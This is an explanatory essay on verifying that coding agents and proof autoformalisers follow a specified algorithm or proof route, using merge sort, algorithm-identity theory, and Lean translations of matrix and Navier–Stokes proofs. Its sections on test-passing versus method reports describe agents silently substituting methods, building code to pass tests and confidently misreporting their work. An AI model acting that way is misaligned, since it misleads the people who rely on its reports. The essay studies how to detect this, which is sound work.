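# Checking that autonomous coding agents follow a specified algorithm or proof strategy

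## What is being checked, and why a correct result does not show it

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write code and run programs. People use such agents to build software, repeat the analyses in scientific papers and, increasingly, write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. They often tell the agent how to reach the goal, such as by sorting records with a particular algorithm, estimating an effect by a particular paper's procedure or proving a theorem by a particular argument. That algorithm, procedure or argument is the specified method. Method adherence means that the delivered work reaches its result by the specified method. A method substitution is the use of a different method, and it is disclosed if the agent reports it and silent otherwise.

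Suppose a person asks an agent for a Python function that sorts a list by bottom-up merge sort, and forbids calls to any library sort. Every merge sort builds a sorted list by merging shorter sorted lists. Princeton's *Mergesort*, a teaching page on the algorithm, describes two ways to organise the merges. The top-down version cuts the list in half, sorts each half recursively and merges the halves. The bottom-up version makes passes over the whole list, merging single items into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on until one merge produces the full sorted list. On a list of 39 items, the top-down version begins with merges that produce blocks of 2, 3, 2 and 5 items, while the bottom-up version produces nineteen blocks of 2 before anything larger. The agent could instead hand over the top-down version, an insertion sort, or a one-line function that calls Python's forbidden built-in sort.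 All of these return the same sorted list as the bottom-up version. The standard Python interpreter's built-in sort belongs to the merge sort family, so an agent that called it could describe the result as a merge sort, which would be misleading but not strictly false.

The other running example is a real exchange reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). It concerns a short theorem about a real symmetric matrix A, a square table of real numbers that mirrors itself across its diagonal. The trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The paper's written proof diagonalises A: it changes to a set of perpendicular axes in which A has its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This change does not affect the trace of A², so it equals λ₁² + … + λₙ², a sum of squares. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen asked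 ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, to write this argument in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean accepted the code that ChatGPT returned, but the code does not diagonalise A. It keeps the original matrix, writes the trace of A² as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, and uses the symmetry aⱼᵢ = aᵢⱼ to turn each product into a square. The specified proof was feasible, since Lean's mathematical library already contains the diagonalisation theorem, under the Lean community's *Spectral theory of hermitian matrices* (real symmetric matrices are a special case of hermitian ones).

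### What an agent leaves behind

A coding agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own machine. A program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. The loop stops when the model replies with a message to the user.

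On the sorting task, an agent might look through the folder, write a sorting function in a new file and run some tests. If one fails on an empty list, the agent edits the file, reruns the tests and ends with a message saying that it has implemented bottom-up merge sort and that all tests pass. The file is the artefact, which is what the agent delivers and a tool can check. An artefact may be a program, a script or a formal proof.

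The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, file edits and tool outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also includes the model's reasoning, but a user may not have all of that reasoning. In the Codex data that Bolin prints, for example, a reasoning step appears as a short summary beside an encrypted block.

The closing message is a self-report, the agent's own statement of what it did. So are comments in the code and answers to later questions. The loop that Bolin describes has no step that compares such statements with the files. Anthropic makes the same distinction using a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

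### What tests and proof checkers accept

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For the sorting task, a test suite might contain a shuffled list, an empty list, a list with repeated items and a list already in order. Top-down merge sort, insertion sort and the forbidden built-in all pass these tests. Such a suite is an outcome check, meaning that it examines only the result. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) makes this point about the tests used to train coding agents, which typically examine only the final state of the files. They can show that a code change passes, but not whether the agent produced it by legitimate engineering or looked up somebody else's fix.

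Proof assistants are much stricter than tests but have the same limitation. A person or an agent usually writes a Lean proof as a series of tactics, commands such as "simplify this expression" or "treat these two cases separately". Each tactic generates part of a fully detailed proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, only checks that every step of that proof follows the rules of the logic. Tactics can be large and complicated, but according to Lean's reference manual, a bug in one does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel still checks what the tactic produced.

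Lean deliberately includes one loophole. Someone who has not finished a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean carries on as if the step had been proved. The placeholder uses an axiom called sorryAx, which Lean's documentation warns can prove anything, so it should not appear in finished work. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through other theorems it uses, so sorryAx appears on the list if any of those proofs contains a "sorry". The check marks in the editor are less thorough, because they can appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it relies on still contains a "sorry".

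For the matrix theorem, if the kernel accepts the proof and the axiom list contains only Lean's standard axioms, the formal statement has a complete proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what the statement means as a separate question, which a human reader still has to judge. Neither the checks nor that judgment shows which argument the proof uses, and Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a principle called proof irrelevance.

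*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes the general case using three objects: the claim a researcher makes, the artefact a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. A well-tested tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but that verdict doesn't show whether the artefact matches the claim, because the AI system wrote the artefact from the researcher's words and the tool never received those words. The same holds for a specified method. The instruction "by diagonalising" was in the request to the chatbot but not in anything the kernel checked.

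A false pass is a run that an outcome check accepts even though the agent did not follow the specified method. The term is narrower than "false positive" in testing, which usually means that a faulty program passes. The chatbot's proof of the matrix theorem is a false pass even though the proof is correct.

### Three questions that come apart

Three things can be checked separately: whether the result is right, whether the agent used the specified method, and whether it truthfully reported the method it used. The answers can combine in almost any way. Suppose an agent is asked for a bottom-up merge sort. If it writes one that loses the leftover items when the length of the list is not a power of two, it has followed the method but got a wrong result. If it delivers a correct top-down version and says so, the result is right and the report is honest, but the agent has substituted another method.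 If it delivers the built-in sort under the heading "bottom-up merge sort", the result is right, but the method is not the one specified and the report is false.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, recorded that last combination in practice. They asked two agents in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and one GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework in another. The instructions required a library of reusable parts and ruled out a monolithic demonstration page. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 tests but could not read its source code. The tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to call the library. In seven of these 12 runs, the page itself performed at least one of four central functions, such as sorting or column resizing, while the library's version of that function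 was unused or did not exist. Those seven runs scored 221 or 222. Four other runs scored 222 with a library that performed these functions, so a high score did not show whether the page relied on the library. One GPT-5.5 run's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing among its "standalone table primitives", but the entire implementation was one file of 1,758 lines, with no library directory.

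The instruction those agents disregarded was about the software's structure and named no algorithm, and a study of two agents on one task cannot establish a general rate. The study does convincingly show that one run can combine a near-perfect score, a missing deliverable and a confident report. Ma and colleagues also replaced the unused library functions with code that does nothing, and the test results did not change.

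Agents' own tests are weak evidence even about whether the result is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in successive stages, the agent's own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did.

An agent that substitutes another method does not necessarily misreport what it did. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small repositories that each offer a proper solution and a shortcut that looks finished, and compares what 14 agent configurations changed on disk with what they said. In 12 runs of this kind, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, but Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. The tasks were tiny and the instruction was one line long, so the results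 may well differ for longer and harder work.

### When the method matters

How much effort the question of method deserves depends on what the person wants the work for. Sometimes the reason is running cost. Tests on short lists accept an insertion sort as readily as a merge sort, but on a million items in random order insertion sort makes around 250 billion comparisons where merge sort needs at most about 20 million. (Cost is no reason to insist on bottom-up over top-down, for which Princeton gives identical bounds.)

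A researcher who asks an agent to replicate a paper's analysis wants to know what that particular analysis yields. The agent's script can apply a different statistical test, exclude different participants or skip the correction for multiple comparisons, and still run without error and produce a result close to the published one. The researcher would still not know what the published analysis yields.

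The case for checking a written proof is similar, and it has become pressing because so much mathematics is now machine-written. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts in October 2026, and about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, according to a count that Eigner and colleagues take from the repository. Translating ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean by machine is called autoformalisation. Eigner and colleagues distinguish two properties that a reader may want from the translation. Statement fidelity means that the formal theorem states exactly what the text claims, which is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the result is true. An author who wants to know whether the derivation on the page is sound also needs argument fidelity, which means that the formal proof follows the text's own route.

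In another exchange, Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The proof relies on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. An author who took Lean's acceptance to mean that the written proof was correct would have left the error in place. According to *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a formalisation that follows the written argument exposes gaps in it that proof automation might otherwise hide.

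Some reasons for checking the method have less to do with finding errors. A regulation, a contract or a study plan filed in advance may specify the procedure, in which case an equally good alternative does not comply, whatever its output. The method also matters for maintenance, because the people who inherit a program have to extend it. A team that ordered a reusable library cannot build on a demonstration page, even if the page passes the same tests. In teaching, the method can be the only thing of value in the answer. The exercises on Princeton's page ask separately for step-by-step records of top-down and bottom-up merge sort, and a correct record of one does not answer the exercise on the other.

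Often, though, the method doesn't matter. If a person just needs the records in order, Python's built-in sort is better than anything an agent would write, because it is shorter, faster and far more widely tested. A mathematician who only wants to know that the trace of A² cannot be negative may well prefer the chatbot's proof to the one by diagonalisation. Anthropic generally advises evaluators against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of a flight-booking exercise and failed the exercise as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

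That advice mostly concerns the order in which an agent works, whereas a specified method is usually a property of what it delivers. An agent may open files in any order, abandon three drafts and still deliver a bottom-up merge sort. But when the method is itself a procedure to carry out, such as the experimental procedure of a paper being replicated, the agent's steps are part of the method, and it must have less freedom to choose them. Many instructions also mention a method only as a suggestion, and the wording does not always make this clear. An agent that sees a better method can say so and either ask first or disclose the change, so that the person who knows why the request included the original method can decide.

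## When a program implements a given algorithm

Bottom-up merge sort, insertion sort and Python's built-in sort all compute the same function. A function in this sense is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, here of each list with its sorted version. An algorithm is a way of working out the output, and one function can have many. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave definitions that settled which functions are computable, but as Yuri Gurevich (2000) points out in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, this left open what an algorithm is.

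Checking method adherence requires a criterion for when a program implements a given algorithm. The criterion must be finer than comparing outputs, which can't distinguish merge sort from insertion sort. It must also be coarser than comparing program texts, which would treat a program with an added comment as a new algorithm, as Doubrovinski (2025) notes in *A metric on programs computing the same function*.

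### Attempts to group programs by algorithm

Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it, so merge sort is one set of programs and quicksort is another. Dividing programs into separate sets requires an equivalence relation between them. Every program must count as the same as itself, sameness must hold in both directions, and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C (transitivity). Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "the same algorithm".

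One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. Starting from (48, 18), it goes to (18, 12), then (12, 6), and returns 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it also passes through (30, 18) and (6, 6). Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out, so it is also reasonable to call them different algorithms.

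Whether a program implements a given algorithm can also depend on what the algorithm is for. Suppose a program passes the output of one subprogram to another. It can store the whole intermediate output, or save memory by recomputing each character whenever the second subprogram needs it, which generally takes much longer. Blass and colleagues observe that this difference is essential where time and memory are tight and an implementation detail where they are not.

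Their most damaging example comes from the way Blass sorts exam papers. He divides them into small stacks, sorts each stack by insertion and then merges the stacks in pairs. This is merge sort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, so for a fixed number of papers, a chain of small changes connects two algorithms that everybody distinguishes. Being the same algorithm is therefore not a transitive relation, even for one person with one purpose.

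Drawing an exact line, for instance by ruling that only stacks of one paper count as merge sort, restores transitivity but makes the boundary arbitrary. This does not refute the conclusion of Blass and colleagues, who were asking about the intuitive notion, which has no such boundary. Someone checking an agent's work can still use an arbitrary boundary, provided it is set before the agent delivers anything. *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) similarly accepts that the choice of equivalence relation is subjective and studies the structure that each choice produces.

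Seiller (2026) abandons equivalence in *Mathematical Informatics*, using the same two versions of Euclid's algorithm as an example. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The converse is false, because a program can find the remainder by long division instead. Implementation is therefore a one-way relation, from the more detailed description to the less detailed one, which cannot be expressed by sorting programs into separate groups. I think this is the right relation for checking an agent's work.

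The person only has to decide whether one program implements a described algorithm, not whether two arbitrary programs are the same. Doubrovinski's alternative, a numerical distance between programs that compute the same function, is no help in practice. He proves that for every function defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate this distance even roughly.

### Algorithms as sequences of states

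Gurevich describes an algorithm by its states, its initial states and a rule that turns each state into the next. A state is a complete description of the computation at one moment. Each step may depend on only a bounded number of values, however large the input. He proves that an abstract state machine, an idealised program built from simple conditional updates, can simulate any such algorithm step for step.

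The account depends on a choice of abstraction level. An algorithm may treat a powerful operation, such as multiplying two matrices, as a single step. Euclid's algorithm gets from (48, 18) to (18, 12) in one step if taking a remainder is a single operation, but needs two if only subtraction is available. Once somebody has fixed the level, two algorithms are equivalent exactly when they have the same states, initial states and rule.

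This equivalence can be too strict. It treats a program that sets x to 1 and then y to 2 as different from one that sets y first, even if nothing depends on the order. Gurevich replies that the right strictness depends on one's goals, and that a stricter equivalence makes his theorem stronger. This defends the theorem well, but a reviewer who applied the same equivalence would reject programs for trivial differences.

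*What Is an Algorithm?* (Moschovakis, 2000) uses merge sort to raise a deeper objection. The recursive definition of merge sort is to sort each half of the list and merge the results, but it doesn't specify which half to sort first, or whether to sort both at once. Each choice gives a different machine, and there is no reason to identify merge sort with one of these machines rather than another. The standard proof that merge sort needs at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons does not depend on the order either. Moschovakis therefore identifies the algorithm with the recursive equations and treats the machines as implementations.

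Gurevich, in *Algorithms vs. Machines*, answered Moschovakis with a state machine for merge sort that allows recursion. Börger and Schewe (2020), in *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms*, find this response unconvincing because the theory behind it did not yet cover recursive algorithms. They add a postulate for algorithms that call copies of themselves, and their version leaves the order of independent calls open.

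The disagreement matters for the sorting task. On a list of eight items, top-down and bottom-up merge sort perform the same seven merges in a different order. Moschovakis's equations allow either order, so a person who asks only for "merge sort" has no reason to reject either program. "Bottom-up" adds a requirement about the order. (On 39 items, the merges themselves differ.)

A state-based account can also miss work done inside a step. Blass and colleagues compare two programs that use a tree of 63 yes-or-no values to choose an output. One reads the six values along a single path, while the other reads all 63. If each program finishes in one step, both have the same states and the same rule, so the account treats them as identical. Blass and colleagues accept this and advise anyone who cares about the extra reading to include it in the state. Similarly, the states won't show a forbidden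 call to a library sort if the reviewer treats "put these items in order" as a single step.

### Hard cases

The simplest case is a function whose only line calls a library merge sort. The function has one step and no merging if sorting is treated as a given operation, but the computation includes merges if the reviewer looks inside the library. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them usually depends on why the person named the algorithm. A student who has to write a merge sort has not done so, while a team that only wants merge sort's running time may be satisfied.

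Suppose instead that the agent writes its own merge sort but adds a check before each merge. If the last item of the left block is no larger than the first item of the right block, the two blocks are already in order and the program skips the merge. On a sorted list of 1,024 items, the check reduces comparisons from 5,120 to 1,023. The list after each pass is the same with or without the check, so the two programs differ in their comparisons but not in the results of their passes. Checking the whole list at the start is a bigger departure, because on sorted input the program then returns without making any passes.

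Blass's exam papers correspond to a common hybrid that sorts short blocks by insertion and then merges them. If the blocks have four items, the hybrid's list after the insertion stage is the same as bottom-up merge sort's list after its second pass, as long as both methods keep equal items in their original order. From then on the two are indistinguishable. The hybrid lacks only the list of sorted pairs that merge sort produces in its first pass, and the term "merge sort" is not precise enough to determine whether that matters.

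The fourth case is finding the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings, which is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order. A recurrence gives this length from the answers for shorter strings. A memoised recursion starts from the full strings and stores each answer the first time it is needed, whereas a bottom-up table computes every answer, starting with the shortest strings. For two identical strings of 1,000 characters, the recursion computes 1,001 answers and the table 1,002,001. The recursion also makes about 1,000 nested calls, enough to reach Python's default limit. Both programs use the same recurrence, so both satisfy a request for "dynamic programming", but only the bottom-up program satisfies a request to fill in the table row by row. The recurrence alone would be too weak a specification, because a plain recursion that stores nothing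 also follows it and can take exponential time.

When code is compiled, an instruction to use a particular algorithm could apply to the source code or to the compiled program, and the two can differ. An optimising compiler may replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n + 1)/2, leaving no loop in the machine code. A checker should examine the source code if the method matters for teaching or maintenance, and the compiled program if it matters for running time or energy use. Translation can also remove the difference between two algorithms. Blass and colleagues point out that on a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the subtraction and division versions of Euclid's algorithm become the same program.

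### A specification for the sorting task

Robin Milner suggested that two programs realise the same algorithm if they do the same "important" computations in the same sequence. Dean (2016), in *Algorithms and the mathematical foundations of computer science*, explains why this is hard to turn into a general definition. Two programs may store a graph differently, so that adding an edge takes three machine steps in one and five in the other. A strict step-by-step match would treat them as different algorithms. A looser match risks pairing only the first and last states, and then any two programs that compute the same function would count as the same algorithm. In a particular case it is usually clear which groups of steps to pair, but only to someone who has already decided which algorithm both programs implement.

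Dean objects that this makes the definition circular. Checking an agent's work avoids this problem because the person has chosen the algorithm and can write down its important computations in advance. Method adherence then means meeting a written specification with five parts: the required steps, the forbidden steps, the intermediate states or invariants (facts that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point), the choices left to the agent, and the computing resources used. For bottom-up merge sort on a list of n items, the specification could read as follows.

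| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Required steps | Start with blocks of one item. In each pass, merge neighbouring blocks in pairs from left to right and keep any leftover block unchanged. Merge by repeatedly comparing the first remaining item of each block and taking the smaller, or the left one if they are equal. Double the block size after each pass, and stop when one block covers the list. Return the list that the last pass produced. |
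| Forbidden steps | Any call to a library routine that sorts or merges, including `sorted`, `list.sort` and `heapq.merge`. Any other method of sorting a block. |
| Intermediate states | After pass k, each successive block of 2ᵏ items is in order and contains the same items as that stretch of the original list. The last block may be shorter. |
| Permitted freedoms | Variable names, the kind of loop and the use of a new list or a reusable buffer. The program may skip a merge after one comparison shows that the two blocks are already in order. |
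| Cost | At most n log₂ n comparisons between items, with the logarithm rounded up, and extra memory proportional to n. |

For the list 5, 2, 7, 4, 3, 1, 8, 6, the first pass of bottom-up merge sort must produce 2, 5, 4, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8. The second pass must produce 2, 4, 5, 7, 1, 3, 6, 8, though the program may skip merging the right half, which is already in order. The third pass produces the sorted list. An ordinary top-down merge sort finishes the left half before starting on the right, so it never produces the list required after the first pass.

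Moschovakis proves that merging blocks of a and b items takes at most a + b − 1 comparisons. The optional check adds one comparison per merge, so a pass over n items still takes at most n comparisons. The limit on comparisons follows from this and the number of passes, which is log₂ n rounded up.

The intermediate states are not enough by themselves, because a program could produce all the right lists by calling the built-in sort on every pair, then on every four items, and so on. The required steps need the final clause about the returned list because a program could otherwise perform every merge, discard the result and return a list it had sorted by insertion.

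Under this specification, the library wrapper and the hybrid fail, and the merge sort that checks before each merge passes. Another person could reasonably allow insertion sort on blocks of up to 16 items, and the hybrid might then pass. Writing the specification still requires judgment, but the person makes these decisions before seeing the program, so they are not tempted to excuse finished work.

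### What no checker can decide

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever calls the library sort, even though the ban on library sorts looks like the easiest requirement to enforce automatically. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program P eventually stops on a given input x. No algorithm can do this correctly for every P and x, a result that goes back to Turing.

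Suppose that a perfect checker existed. Take any P and x, with P written as a Turing machine so that it cannot call Python's library itself, and construct this program:

```python
def my_sort(items):
    simulate(P, x)   # a simulator that uses no library sort
    return sorted(items)
```

If P stops on x, the simulation ends and `my_sort` calls the library sort. If P runs forever, that call never happens. The checker's answer about `my_sort` would therefore reveal whether P stops on x. Since P and x were arbitrary, a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Searching the text for the word `sorted` does not help, because the word appears whether or not the call ever happens.

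Checking whether a program's results are correct faces a similar limit. Rice's theorem, which Doubrovinski uses in his proofs, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a given function, such as sorting. Programmers still routinely review and test sorting functions.

They can do so because a reviewer does not have to judge every possible program. The reviewer can require code in a checkable form and reject anything else, even code that might be good. For the sorting task, the rules could allow one self-contained function with no imports, no code generated at run time, and no calls except to a short list of functions such as `len` and `range`. A simple tool can then list every call in the text. If the library sort is not among them, the function cannot call it. `my_sort` fails this check whatever P does.

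The rules need care in a language as flexible as Python. A program can give the library sort another name, or redefine `len` so that it sorts something. Even comparing two items can run arbitrary code if their type defines its own comparison. The rules therefore also have to forbid redefining the permitted functions and limit the input to plain numbers or strings.

Such rules reject some harmless programs, for example one that calls `sorted` in a branch that never runs. In a short function this is easy to fix, since the agent can delete the branch and resubmit the code. It is harder when the function belongs to a large existing program, because the rules must cover everything the function calls, and the team may be unable to rewrite code it did not write. The reviewer can then approve particular library functions by name and leave the rest of the program unchecked, but must trust those functions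 to do what their documentation describes.

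## When a formal proof follows the argument it was given

Someone reviewing a sorting program can inspect its intermediate lists, count its comparisons and ban library calls. A reviewer can also inspect the steps of a formal proof, but the proof checker's logic cannot express the difference between one argument and another.

### Why Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal

In Lean, every statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The number 5 is an object of the type "natural number", and a proof that 5 is odd is an object of the type "5 is odd". Two natural numbers can differ, as 5 and 6 do, but the rule of proof irrelevance makes all proofs of one statement equal. The kernel accepts this one-line theorem:

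```lean
theorem same (p : Prop) (a b : p) : a = b := rfl
```

Here p is any statement, a and b are any two proofs of it, and `rfl` is the standard proof that two things are equal by definition. Proof irrelevance is useful because Lean programs often pair data with a proof about it, such as a position in a list with a proof that the list is long enough. The rule makes position 3 the same object whichever proof accompanies it.

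It also means that nobody can write a Lean theorem asserting that a proof uses diagonalisation. Suppose that "uses diagonalisation" were a property of proofs that Lean could express. The written proof that tr(A²) ≥ 0 and the chatbot's substitute would be proofs of one statement, so Lean would treat them as equal, and equal objects have all their properties in common. The property would hold of both or of neither. (Sorting functions are no easier, since Lean can prove that two functions are equal if they always return the same output.)

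Even without proof irrelevance, a proof checker would accept any valid proof, so acceptance would still not show which method the proof used. Proof irrelevance only prevents the person from adding the method to the theorem as a further condition. The proof remains in the compiled file, where a separate program can list the lemmas it cites, much as `#print axioms` lists the axioms.

### Two kinds of fidelity

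Eigner and colleagues list the requirements for statement fidelity. The formal theorem must concern the same objects as the text, with the same hypotheses, the same conclusion, including every number, and the same quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") in the same order. It must also preserve the text's presuppositions, so that every object named in the text exists. Argument fidelity requires all this and also that the formal proof follow the author's route through the same intermediate statements and ideas.

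Statement fidelity and argument fidelity overlap in a long paper because each lemma is both a statement and a step in the argument for the main theorem. If the formal version of a lemma differs slightly from the original, the main theorem can still have perfect statement fidelity while its proof loses argument fidelity.

Even the formal statements often fail to match the originals. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon disputed this on the community's forum. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but a user who went through those statements reported that he could not find one without a fatal error. Forum posts are not a systematic audit, but the other AI systems Meta had used to check the translations for faithfulness evidently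 missed a great deal.

### When two proofs are the same

Mathematicians asked when two proofs are really the same long before proof assistants existed. David Hilbert considered including a 24th problem in his 1900 list of 23 open problems but left it out. The historian Rüdiger Thiele published it about a century later from Hilbert's notebooks. The problem asks for criteria of simplicity for proofs and for a general theory of proof methods. Hilbert added that anyone with two proofs of one theorem should keep working until they can derive each from the other, or until they can see exactly which different assumptions and tools the proofs use.

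In the early 1970s the logician Dag Prawitz suggested a more exact criterion, by which two formal proofs are the same if they reduce to the same normal form, which is what remains after removing every detour. For example, here are two ways to prove that 6 × 7 is even. The first proves the lemma that 2a × b is always even, because it equals 2 × (ab), and then applies it with a = 3 and b = 7. The second uses the equation 6 × 7 = 2 × (3 × 7) directly. Normalising the first proof replaces the lemma with its proof, with 3 and 7 filled in. This gives the second proof, so the two are the same by Prawitz's criterion.

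For checking an agent's work, this criterion can be too coarse. An author who asked for a proof that uses the lemma probably wanted the lemma, but normalisation removes it. In classical logic, which most mathematics uses, the criterion also counts all proofs of a statement as the same, as Yves Lafont showed. Given any two proofs of a statement S and an irrelevant statement C, the first proof also proves "S or C" and the second also proves "if C, then S", although neither uses C. Combining them gives a third proof of S. The usual rules for removing detours can reduce this third proof to either of the original two, so all three count as the same proof. Logicians have found restricted rules that avoid this problem, but these require choices that an ordinary written proof does not settle.

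As with algorithms, the person can avoid the general question by saying in advance which steps matter. A specification for the trace theorem could require the proof to use an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors (perpendicular vectors of length 1 that A only stretches, shrinks or reverses) and the fact that the trace is the same in every basis. It could also require the final inequality to depend on both. Without that last requirement, an agent could establish both and then prove the inequality without them.

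### Two short proofs that changed in translation

Bastounis and colleagues chose two theorems simple enough for a reader to see exactly what the chatbot changed. The faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 uses the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². It also includes the claim that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. So the inequality would not follow even if the factorisation were correct.

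The chatbot's factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), removes both errors. Its first factor is a square and its second is nonnegative for x ≥ −1, so p(x) ≥ 0.

The user wanted this argument in Lean and code that compiles, but no answer could provide both, because the argument's first equation is false and a faithful version would not compile. To respect the argument, the chatbot would have had to stop at that equation and report the error. Whether its proof counts as a substitution also depends on how closely the user specified the method. The proof follows the instruction "factorise p and check the signs of the factors", but it does not follow the written argument.

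No such conflict excuses the second case, the trace theorem, because its written proof is correct. In symbols, that proof writes A = QDQᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues and the columns of Q are the eigenvectors, so that QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Then

tr(A²) = tr(QD²Qᵀ) = tr(D²QᵀQ) = tr(D²) = λ₁² + … + λₙ² ≥ 0.

The chatbot's proof works with the entries of A instead:

tr(A²) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ = Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ² ≥ 0.

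For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the written proof adds the squares of the eigenvalues, 3 and −1, to get 9 + 1 = 10. The chatbot's proof adds the squares of the entries to get 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The totals always agree, but the proofs add different squares.

The chatbot did more than leave out an unnecessary step. The written proof does use the same double sum, Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, after changing to the eigenvector basis, and Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean version "simply omits the change of basis". But normalisation would not remove the diagonalisation. At most, it would replace the citation of the diagonalisation theorem with a long construction of the eigenvectors. The difference is clearer under Hilbert's test, because the written proof needs a full set of eigenvectors and the chatbot's needs only aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. The written proof also shows that tr(A²) is the sum of the squared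 eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue can exceed the square root of tr(A²) in size, whereas the chatbot's calculation doesn't involve eigenvalues at all.

Bastounis and colleagues explain both results by how such a system typically works. It takes a theorem already stated in Lean and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof guided by the written one, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Any proof of the theorem that compiles ends this loop. If the written proof is wrong, the loop can end only when the draft departs from it. If the written proof is right but longer than necessary, nothing in the loop favours keeping the extra steps. This explanation is a reconstruction, and two exchanges can't show how often such changes happen, but the reasoning applies to any system whose only test is whether the code compiles.

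### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same authors then turned to a more consequential proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal AI system had found flows that break down in finite time, and released a written paper and a Lean formalisation together.

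OpenAI describes the code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the paper and in a companion paper on the related Euler equations. The two main Navier–Stokes theorems state that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and smooth external forces for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. One theorem is for unbounded space and also requires the fluid's energy to stay bounded, and the other is for space that repeats periodically. They correspond to alternatives C and D in the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. The code departs from the paper's proofs in at least two places. OpenAI's description mentions only the results, but readers could easily assume that the code follows the proofs too.

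The first mismatch is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper. The lemma concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined, and the operator N = (√2 − 1)∂₁ + ∂₂, which measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction. Given a smooth function F with average zero, the lemma finds the function N⁻¹F that N turns into F, and limits the size of its derivatives. The paper and the code give these limits:

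| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Written paper | The derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m are at most a constant times the largest derivative of F up to order m + 4. |
| Lean code | The same, but with derivatives of F up to order m + 5. |

The paper gets its count by splitting F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant, N multiplies wave k by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so finding N⁻¹F means dividing by that number. Because √2 is irrational, the number is zero only when k is zero, but it can be small, and dividing by it can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by a further |k|ᵐ. A bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F keeps wave k below about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both enlargements its size is at most about 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k at distance about r from the origin grows in proportion to r, so the waves add up to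 roughly the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With only m + 3 derivatives, the terms would be 1/r and the sum would be infinite, so this argument needs exactly four extra derivatives.

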